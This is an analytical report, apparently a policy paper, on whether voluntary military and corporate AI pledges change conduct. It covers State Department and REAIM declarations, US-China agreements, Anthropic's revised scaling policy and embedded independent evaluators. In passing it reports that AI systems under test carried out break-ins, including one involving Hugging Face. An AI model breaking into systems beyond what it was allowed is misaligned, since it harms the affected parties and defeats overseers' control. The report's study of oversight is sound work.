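
### An American list of good practice

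The most detailed of these pledges is the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The department issued the first version on 16 February 2023 (Inside Unmanned Systems, *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*). It launched a revised version with ten measures that November, when 45 other states had joined. They included Britain, which has an advanced AI industry, and Malawi and Liberia, which do not.

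Under the ten measures, states should review whether their military AI is lawful, train the people who use it, and give each system a well-defined purpose. According to a US Defense Department article posted by Joint Base San Antonio, systems should also be auditable, rigorously tested throughout their life cycles, and able to detect and avoid unintended behaviour. Senior officials should review the uses with the most serious consequences.

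The declaration's wording leaves states a lot of discretion. Under the text in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, states should take "appropriate measures", and they accept that "artificial intelligence" and "autonomy" are open to a range of interpretations. "Auditable" means auditable by a state's own defence staff, so outsiders gain no access. The February version also included an instruction to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons, which the State Department dropped from the November text.

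China did not join. Amber Wang of the South China Morning Post reported that analysts thought Beijing was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its own military options.

Governments organised some follow-up to the declaration. In March 2024 the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries at a first plenary meeting, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). By then 54 states had endorsed the declaration. They planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. It is unclear what the groups have achieved since, or how much the Trump administration values a project it inherited.

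### Rules older than the promise

A state can attend meetings on military AI without changing how its army behaves. Better evidence of change would be a new doctrine, weapons review procedure or training that the state would not otherwise have introduced.

The United States complied with much of the declaration from the start because it had written its own existing policy into the text. Its Defense Department adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. In January 2023, three weeks before the first version of the declaration, the department reissued a directive that requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The declaration might still make these policies harder for a later administration to abandon, but that effect would be visible only if an administration tried to abandon them.

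Britain's Ministry of Defence published a directive on dependable AI in November 2024, a year after Britain joined a pledge on military AI. But the directive put into practice a policy that the ministry had announced in 2022, so it might well have appeared without the pledge.

For Malawi, most of the ten measures apply only if its forces buy systems that contain AI. Before buying a drone, it could ask the supplier for test results, train operators in the drone's limits, and have lawyers review the weapon. It is unclear whether Malawi has done any of this. A legal review would be weak evidence that the declaration changed Malawi's conduct, because a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to review new weapons. A request for test results would be stronger evidence, but the declaration does not oblige suppliers to provide them, and a state without technical staff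 would struggle to judge any results it received.

### Three summits with shrinking support

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. The first, in The Hague in February 2023, produced a "call to action". The South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported that more than 60 countries signed, including the United States and China. Human rights experts objected that the statement was not binding and did not deal with weapons such as AI-guided drones.

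| Summit | Text | States endorsing it | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 or more than 60, depending on the account | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 later | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

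The lower figure for The Hague comes from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies. In A Coruña, Spain, 85 states attended and 35 signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS counted 40 later that month, and the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45, including Ghana, Kenya and Senegal as well as Britain, France and Japan. The total is still rising slowly but remains well below Seoul's.

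Support fell as the promises became more specific. The A Coruña text contains 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training. States also agreed to share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security". Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute who advised on the process, told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. This is what one would expect if states had signed the earlier texts because those texts required little.

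Politics may explain the decline as much as content does. Delegates said tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitate to sign any joint text. RSIS mentions the dispute over a possible American annexation of Greenland, and says the summit also lost momentum when it was postponed from 2025. With only three summits, and both the wording and the politics changing between them, it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

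The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each fears that restraint will let an adversary get ahead. He added that Russia and China were moving very fast, and that this made both AI development and responsible use more urgent. The race models rest on the same reasoning, which suggests that a state might stay out of a pledge even if it thought the principles sensible.

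China says it prefers to address military AI through the UN. It recommended this at The Hague but still signed the call to action there, so the preference doesn't fully explain why it refused the next two texts. Russia has been further from the process throughout. The Dutch hosts did not invite it to the first summit, and it has long maintained that existing international law is sufficient for autonomous weapons. In 2024 it also voted against a UN resolution on military AI sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, so moving the subject to the UN would not by itself bring Russia in.

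For states with little technical capacity, the most important gap in the A Coruña text may be the lack of a central network of experts to spread knowledge and build capacity. A commission set up through the earlier summits had recommended one, but governments left it out, along with a permanent forum for dialogue. RSIS thought they were wary of the resources that new bodies would need. So Kenya agreed to principles on testing and risk assessment without gaining a new source of people to help it apply them.

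Three years after the Hague summit, states had yet to put the principles into practice. In A Coruña, the UN research institute UNIDIR led discussions on how to do so, which the outcome document had named as a priority (UNIDIR, 2026).

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China's official summary included the same point. This was the first time China had said so, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), and Biden's national security adviser called the agreement an important first step.

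The pledge to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons required no change of policy from the United States, whose 2022 nuclear review had already promised this. It may have been a larger concession for China. The Pentagon had estimated that China had 500 operational warheads, while the United States had 1,770 deployed. A state with a smaller arsenal has more to fear from a surprise attack, and so has more reason to want machines that speed up its warning and response. But there is no public evidence that China intended to let software decide on a launch, and its leaders have an obvious interest in keeping that decision for themselves.

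The statement also covers only the final decision, so two governments could both comply while relying on AI to very different degrees. An officer with six minutes to act on an AI system's warning of incoming missiles still makes that decision, but may have little basis for rejecting the warning.

Outsiders cannot inspect nuclear command systems, but they can see how governments vote. In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. The A Coruña text then omitted its commission's proposal for a binding agreement on human control of nuclear decisions, and three nuclear-armed states (Britain, France and Pakistan) signed the version without it. None of this breaks the promise Biden and Xi made in 2024, because a government can mean to keep humans in control and still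 object to other parts of a resolution, or to letting non-nuclear states set its terms. But it suggests that the 2024 statement had not made the United States or China more willing to accept outside obligations on the subject.

The statement came with no programme of further work, and Biden left office two months later. Talks on nuclear arms had already stalled, and the officials who met in Geneva were not believed to have discussed nuclear decisions.

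### A channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade talks. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, before Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

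This time the two governments published closely matching texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Both announce a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses the term super intelligence where the Chinese text uses AI, and sets the next exchange "by" November rather than "in" November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave the same account as the official Chinese text.

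Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. If criminals used a Chinese open-weight model to break into an American bank, Washington might expect a warning, while Beijing could say that it neither controlled the model's users nor knew about the attack. A military drone that malfunctioned near the other country's ships would be a clearer case, but it might instead be covered by the planned memorandum on military crisis communication, which China announced at the same time.

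The channel was probably not operating by the end of November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It was not operational in the middle of the month, and no public report since then shows either government using it. The lack of reports is weak evidence about later use, because governments could keep an alert secret and there may have been no incident to report.

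The dialogue could produce more than an exchange of opinions, since Bessent expected the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials held a separate round of the dialogue, as promised.

Both governments also set limits on what such talks could become. Trump said after the September summit that the United States led by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News. In the race model, a bigger lead lets a developer take more precautions, but Trump treated the lead as a reason to share less. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not drift toward global governance. China's foreign ministry welcomed further talks with Washington but wanted the UN to remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is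 willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

The arrangement also leaves out every other state. Neither the United States nor China has promised to share any warning they exchange about a dangerous model with other countries whose hospitals or banks use it.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The November 2026 understanding on military decisions is the broadest of the three between the United States and China. It is also the least certain, because no written statement records it. The public knows about it mainly from Bessent's television interview the next day, in which he described it in two ways.

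In the first version, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the second, as The Straits Times quoted him, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would require human involvement even when a drone selects a single vehicle as a target, while the second would let the drone do so alone once a commander had approved the wider operation. It is hard to imagine any government starting a war without a human being involved anyway.

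The Chinese accounts are even vaguer. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. That account does not mention military decisions. The line Rediff (2026) quoted from Xinhua's report is equally general. The Chinese readout did include a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent may have accurately reported something that Beijing preferred not to publish, or he may have turned a general remark into a specific commitment.

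Trump and Xi could have put their agreement on military AI in writing. On the same day, they issued a joint declaration with President Putin that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" (Anews, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). Officials already had that wording from the Cold War, whereas a text on military AI would have needed new negotiations. Still, without even one agreed sentence on military AI, each government can more easily deny the other's interpretation.

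*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an adversary does. He thought that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The United States is also expanding its capacity. In a speech on 30 September, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to increase the use of AI and drones. Humans could still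 take part in decisions under such a command, but they would have to take part in more of them.

American law could provide clearer evidence. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills intended to preserve human accountability and skills as the armed forces adopt AI. Congress has not passed either. If it did, the new rules would bind only the United States. Their passage also would not show that the Shenzhen understanding had caused them, since Kelly proposed them five months earlier.

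### What outsiders could check

Some of these pledges are easier to verify than others. A government can publish a doctrine or hold a meeting in public, but it is unlikely to show a rival the software in its command systems.

| Pledge | What an outsider could observe | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration and REAIM texts | Published doctrine, training rules and procedures for weapons reviews | Whether units follow them, and how thorough the tests are |
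| Human control of nuclear decisions, 2024 | Official policy and UN votes | How far officers depend on AI warnings and advice |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Named contacts, announced test calls and regular meetings | Most alerts, and incidents that a government chose not to report |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | A written text, new laws or doctrine | Whether a person made a decision or only approved a machine's |

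Even with inspectors, it would be difficult to establish whether a person had exercised judgement in approving a target. If an operator approved 200 proposed targets in an hour, an average of 18 seconds each, the log would show a human approval for every one, whether or not the operator had considered it. Security companies could at least count break-ins after the 2015 hacking agreement, but there is no comparable public count of military decisions made by machines.

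### Habit or empty gesture

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Officials who have met know whom to call and what the other side means by its terms, and they may be better at telling an accident from an attack. This case for talks does not depend on anyone verifying a promise, and it is close to Chayes and Chayes's argument about official routine.

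Older military talks between China and the United States give this view some support. In November 2026, officers from both countries spent three days in Shanghai discussing safety at sea and in the air, according to Arab News' *China, US hold annual maritime military safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The talks are held under a 1998 agreement and have continued through several changes of government. Outsiders can confirm that the meetings take place but can't tell whether they have made pilots fly more carefully.

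The same channel has failed during crises, when relations were worst. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a call from the US defence secretary. The talks resumed in 2024.

Sceptics think the AI talks do even less. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. The article also reported analysts' view that competition left little room for more than symbolic agreements. Leaders get credit for such agreements immediately, and Bessent presented the Shenzhen understanding as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. If nobody can detect a breach, p in the earlier condition is close to zero,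 so a signatory will keep the pledge only if doing so requires almost no sacrifice or it expects the other side to reciprocate.

The sceptics are more convincing about Shenzhen than about the incident channel. Governments are tempted to secretly break promises to restrain their own weapons, but two governments that both fear an accidental war gain from honest warnings. Non-binding communication can help them, as it did in the climate games with a known threshold. But some warnings harm the government that sends them. A government would probably tell its rival about a drone drifting toward the rival's ships. It would be much less willing to admit that it had lost control of a secret cyberweapon, because the warning would reveal both the weapon and the failure.

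Confidence in the channel should therefore depend on whether either government uses it to send a warning that embarrasses itself, or at least on whether officials keep meeting during a serious dispute. The second test may come soon. The two countries began this dialogue within their trade consultations, and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips and Beijing threatened countermeasures, but the leaders still met. If the truce lapses, they will have to decide whether to keep the AI talks separate from the trade dispute. In 2022, China did not keep its military talks separate from the dispute over Taiwan.

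## What happened when keeping a pledge was costly

A pledge is most informative when the signatory would gain by breaking it (c well above zero in the earlier notation). Most of the conduct described so far does not meet this condition, because the signatories promised things they already did or had no means of doing. Five episodes since 2025 come closer. All occurred at Google, Anthropic or OpenAI, and in each a promise conflicted with launching a product, competing with a rival or meeting a government's demands.

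### Google's late safety report

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat rival systems by "meaningful margins", without publishing any safety results. It had signed the Seoul commitments ten months earlier. In the text reproduced by AGORA, companies promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to report publicly on its capabilities and limitations, and to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in the assessment. Google had also promised at the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major new models, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025).

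Google was under pressure from competition with other developers. It said it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap", and within days it had made the model available to all its free users. TIME reported that Google published a model card, its usual summary of how it built and tested a model, 22 days after the release, and that the card had only a brief section on safety. Google published detailed safety results on 28 April. They showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. Google mentioned outside testers but didn't name them.

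That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter calling the delay a breach of trust. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports Google's reply that it was keeping its commitments and that outsiders, including Britain's AI Security Institute, tested its models. Google also told TIME that it had given the institute this model only after the release. The institute is one of the most capable government testing bodies, yet it had to wait until the public could use the model.

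The wording of the Seoul text helps Google because it sets no deadline for public reporting and requires companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Google said it had run its own safety tests before the launch. If so, it probably kept the promise to assess the risks. In *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, even PauseAI, the campaign group that published the letter, accused Google only of violating the "spirit" of that promise. PauseAI had a stronger case on the promise to explain the role of governments, because Google had not answered when Fortune asked about it directly in April.

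Google's other defence was weaker. Its head of product for Gemini said the model had no card because the release was "experimental", meaning a limited trial before the full launch, but it is hard to call a release to hundreds of millions of people limited. The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, which would include public releases labelled experimental.

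Google had the staff and, by its own account, the test results, so lack of capacity can't explain the delay. Competition can explain why Google didn't postpone the launch for a few weeks, but it doesn't explain as well why no report was ready or why Google took five months to name its testers. Publishing the report may have been a low priority.

Other companies also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later. It published no report for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. By late August, xAI had not published one for Grok 4, released in July.

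The pledge did have one visible effect. It gave the parliamentarians a text to hold Google to, and Google disclosed more once they complained.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise was much more demanding. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out which safeguards it would need before its models reached certain levels of capability. Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Many readers understood this as a promise to stop if the safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities.

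The policy seems to have changed Anthropic's conduct while the cost was moderate. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to build better classifiers, which filter out dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. The company switched on these stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, in May 2025. It says it applied them even in some cases where it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. This is the company's own account, and it had another reason to build the filters, since they also protect it from blame for an attack. But Anthropic has linked a specific expense to a specific promise, which few other signatories have done.

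Anthropic had also begun to loosen the policy by then. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next capability level by the time it developed models at the current one. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. A forum post that month, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, accused the company of retreating.

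Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, went much further and removed the promise to pause.

| Situation | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can't put adequate safeguards in place | Implied that it would pause | No general promise to pause |
| Rivals reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Might lower its own safeguards | Keeps its ASL-3 safeguards but does not promise stronger ones |
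| Anthropic has a significant lead | No separate rule | Delays as needed, for as long as the lead lasts |
| All leading rivals have strong safeguards | No separate rule | Matches them, and delays until it can |

The company's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new rule for a company in the lead follows the logic of the race model.

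Anthropic also said the thresholds had been harder to use than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models come out before they finish. Some of the safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

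Critics objected mainly that Anthropic had broken the expectation that its policy was binding. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting at Anthropic, answered that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. He conceded that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. A commenter on the piece replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

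Anthropic broadened the escape clause in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund found that the 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version also allowed this when any rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

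Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, but publishing a report admitting high risk and justifying deployment probably would not. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse. But they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have required expensive safeguards or a pause.

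Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the promise before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind. Nobody knows what it would have chosen. The decision suggests that the company took the promise seriously, since it could have left the promise in the document if it had felt no pressure to keep it. It also shows a weakness of pledges that signatories write for themselves, because withdrawing a pledge in advance is easier than breaking it later.

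Anthropic's rewrite is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to hold back models with unmanageable risks. But the Seoul text lets a company's approach "evolve" if the company publicly explains why, as Anthropic did. A signatory can therefore abandon much of what it promised to do and still keep its promise to explain itself.

### A dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic published version 3.0 during a dispute with the US defence department over its limits on how the department could use its models. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* presented the two events together. It cited reports that the US forces that raided Venezuela to seize Nicolás Maduro had used Claude, Anthropic's model, and that chief executive Dario Amodei had raised the subject with Palantir, Anthropic's defence partner.

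The timing is weak evidence that the Pentagon caused the rewrite. The Responsible Scaling Policy deals with catastrophic risks from the models themselves and leaves other concerns largely to a separate usage policy, so removing the promise to pause would not have given the Pentagon the freedom of use it wanted. Political pressure may have mattered indirectly, since Anthropic cited Washington's turn against regulation as one of its reasons for the rewrite.

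The dispute involves a pressure that the race models leave out. A government can encourage companies to make safety pledges and also, as a customer, press them to drop limits it finds inconvenient. The company's cost, c, then includes lost contracts and the hostility of the state that regulates it.

Technical strength may offset some of that pressure. A defence official told Axios that the department was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now". The remark suggests that Anthropic could hold out because the department had no easy replacement, though the official was unnamed and spoke for one side of the negotiation. A smaller developer with an ordinary model would have found it harder to refuse. Anthropic may also have had motives besides principle, because a company known for caution could lose staff and customers by giving way.

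### Pauses after the incidents

From July to September 2026, OpenAI paused some work on its most advanced models and shelved a planned release, and Anthropic paused some of its work. The pauses followed break-ins by AI systems that were being tested, the kind of incident that Finland and Norway cited in their call. The best-known break-in involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

This conduct matches the Seoul promise to hold back models whose risks a company can't control, but the order of events suggests that the pledge probably wasn't the main cause. A company acting mainly on the pledge would likely have stopped when its tests showed a model nearing a danger threshold, before anything went wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which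 arose much earlier in development. The Seoul text requires companies to assess a model before deployment, but only "as appropriate" before and during training.

Anthropic's pauses came months after it had dropped its promise to pause, so a developer evidently doesn't need such a promise to stop some of its work. The old policy may still have helped, because it left the company with staff and procedures for judging risks. Chayes and Chayes would expect such routines to outlast the rule behind them.

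The incidents gave both companies self-interested reasons to stop, because a developer that cannot control its models during a test may damage its own systems as well as other people's. Similar self-interest probably explains Responsible Care's better record on accidents.

Developers also have a legal reason to be cautious, because the victims of a break-in can sue whether or not the developer has signed a pledge. California now requires frontier developers to report certain incidents, which could make a failure more visible and more expensive. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that the law gives no one authority over deployment, so no one could use it to order a pause.

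Public pressure probably influenced the later decisions more than the first ones. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that researchers had left Anthropic and spoken publicly about threats to human survival before Amodei called for a slower pace in September.

The incidents are the most plausible trigger for the pauses, with the law and public alarm adding pressure to stop. Pledges may have influenced what the companies paused and how they explained it, but the events can be explained without them. Pausing did put the companies at a disadvantage, because it gave rivals time to catch up. But they sacrificed less than Anthropic's old policy had implied, which was to stop for as long as the safeguards were inadequate.

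### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with about the same access as employees. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Such access exposes a company to leaks and to criticism it can't control.

Anthropic acted within about a month. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms. The six evaluators have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, privileged legal correspondence or, as a rule, the models' design. METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only passages that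 fall into narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. Version 3.0 required outside review only in limited circumstances, and Williams and Freund reported that the company argued broader review was not yet feasible because no well-established organisations could do it. Eight months later an outside team was working in Anthropic's offices. The summer's incidents may have changed the company's mind before Amodei announced the pledge, in which case it recorded a decision already made. But it also set a public standard and made delay embarrassing.

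OpenAI scaled back Altman's pledge to give outside assessors employee-level access. In October the company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for a first phase of work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms gave them less access than Altman had pledged.

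A company that has made several overlapping pledges can choose which one to be judged by. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. Mowshowitz suspected that OpenAI was retreating from Altman's promise to the weaker accord, though he hoped the first phase would lead to more.

By December, one company had largely done what it promised and the other had done part of it. Both had the money and the technical staff, so the difference probably reflects how much access each was willing to give. Such pledges will be harder to keep when an embedded team wants to publish something that could delay a launch. There is also no agreement on who should pay evaluators across the industry, and an evaluator that depends on a developer for its income may hesitate to embarrass that developer.

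### Whether competition wears pledges down

Rost asserts that voluntary commitments erode because when one developer weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow, but does not test this claim. The paper's ratings of voluntary commitments come from a single analyst, and Rost offers the patterns across six forms of AI governance as hypotheses.

The episodes give the claim some support. Google launched a model before its safety report was ready, and its rivals did much the same. Anthropic said it could not keep a promise its competitors had not made. One would expect this behavior if b, the benefit from reciprocity, had fallen close to zero.

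But a company that wants to drop a promise for any reason can blame its rivals, and outsiders can't easily check whether that is true. Also, if competition weakens pledges, one company should loosen its rules first and others should follow. The late safety reports of 2025 don't clearly show that pattern. OpenAI's 22-day delay in publishing its safety report for Deep Research began before Google's delay, and the two companies might have been careless independently.

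Competition can also push standards up. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Anthropic has an interest in claiming that influence, but Altman's quick endorsement of embedded evaluators is harder to explain without rivalry over reputation. The result at OpenAI also shows the limit of such rivalry, since a company can match a competitor's announcement much more easily than its conduct.

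The companies mostly accepted burdens that they could limit. Filters, a temporary pause and a team of six visitors all take money or time, but the company can predict roughly how much. Anthropic withdrew its open-ended promise to stop, and keeping a promise like that could make a developer lose its place among the leaders. Competition therefore seems to put the most demanding pledges at the greatest risk, while companies can still keep some moderately demanding ones. Google's late report doesn't fit this pattern, because the promise was easy to keep and the company still didn't keep it on time.

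2026 was also an unusual year. Several of the sacrifices companies made followed incidents that had frightened both them and the public. If that fear fades while competition continues, the same companies may not make similar sacrifices again.

### Developers that attract less attention

All five episodes concern large American companies, partly because those companies publish promises that outsiders can cite against them. PauseAI's British director told TIME that his group had focused on Google because its AI laboratory, DeepMind, is based nearby in London, though he was also concerned about apparent violations elsewhere. The best-documented breaches may therefore be those closest to active campaign groups or interested reporters.

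The closest known parallel in China is Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3, though the company's motive is unclear. If a Chinese developer had delayed a model because its tests went badly, it might have described the delay as a technical problem or told only its government.

A smaller company may report no pauses because its models are well behind the frontier and have never reached a danger threshold. It may equally have skipped a test without anyone noticing. Unless there is a published rule or an outside observer, the public can't tell whether a company kept its pledge when doing so was difficult.

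## Which design features go with changed conduct

A pledge's drafters control its text, but not how strong the competition is or how much governments trust each other. At least eight features of the text could influence whether signatories change their conduct.

| Feature | Meaning | Evidence for | Evidence against | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise wording | Outsiders can tell whether a signatory has done what it promised | Government case studies: clear standards for publishing data fared better than loose ones for bank supervision | Security cases: vague nuclear promises came with deep cuts, while a precise satellite pledge changed little | Laboratory games, where every pledge is an exact sum |
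| Duties matched to capacity | Each signatory promises what it is able to do | Games: in successful unequal groups, rich players tended to offer more | Security cases: 37 states gave up satellite tests they had never shown they could run | Statistical studies and company audits |
| Dated public reporting | Signatories publish something by a set day | Company audits: Meta and Nvidia published frameworks around the Seoul deadline | Statistical studies: Global Compact members reported regularly without clear improvement | Race models and most security cases |
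| Outside verification | Someone other than the signatory checks its conduct | Statistical studies: chemical companies improved after certification became compulsory | Statistical studies: certified British sites complied no better | Company audits, which have not compared verified with unverified pledges |
| Cost of withdrawal | A signatory loses something by leaving or weakening the pledge | Models: agreements hold when members who break them face sanctions | Security cases: sanctions did not end China's disputed missile exports | Statistical studies of companies |
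| Benefits reserved for members | Only signatories that keep their word receive them | Statistical studies: trade treaties worked better than most others | Security cases: China won relief from sanctions three times, and new accusations followed | Company audits |
| Technical help | Stronger members give weaker ones staff, tools or money | Government records: joint tests let Kenya's institute take part in work on Swahili | Company audits: a free template did not produce the missing frameworks | Games, where every player understands the task |
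| Route into law | Legislators or regulators can turn the promise into a duty | Company audits: developers improved their frameworks as legal deadlines approached | Statistical studies: most treaties outside trade and finance missed their aims | Games and most security cases |

### How the features work together

Under the condition given earlier, a signatory keeps its pledge when c ≤ p·r + b. Precise wording, reports due by set dates and outside verification raise p, the chance that others see a breach. Consequences for withdrawing, benefits reserved for participants and a way to turn the pledge into law raise r, the loss a signatory suffers if others see its breach.

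Because p and r multiply, exposing a breach achieves little if nobody acts on it. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 3 to the right-hand side when r is 5, but only 0.6 when r is 1. The standards against terrorist financing fit this reasoning because banks acted on the published lists, whereas members of the Global Compact had little to fear from their own reports.

Drafters can make compliance easier for a signatory with little technical capacity by giving it the means to do something difficult, or by asking it for something easy. Both raise compliance, but only the first changes conduct, so drafters who match duties to capacity need to avoid asking for so little that nothing changes.

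More precise wording can also reduce the number of signatories, as it may have done at the military AI summit in A Coruña. This matters more when the states that decline to sign have frontier developers. With a stricter text on frontier models, the signatories would still govern the same companies if ten states without developers declined to sign, but they would lose most of those companies if the United States declined.

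The evidence can't cleanly separate the effects of the eight features. If each is either present or absent, there are 256 possible combinations, and governments and companies have made only about a dozen prominent AI pledges. Signatories also choose the design. A government may accept inspectors mainly where it already intends to comply, so pledges with inspectors could look effective even if the inspectors made no difference.

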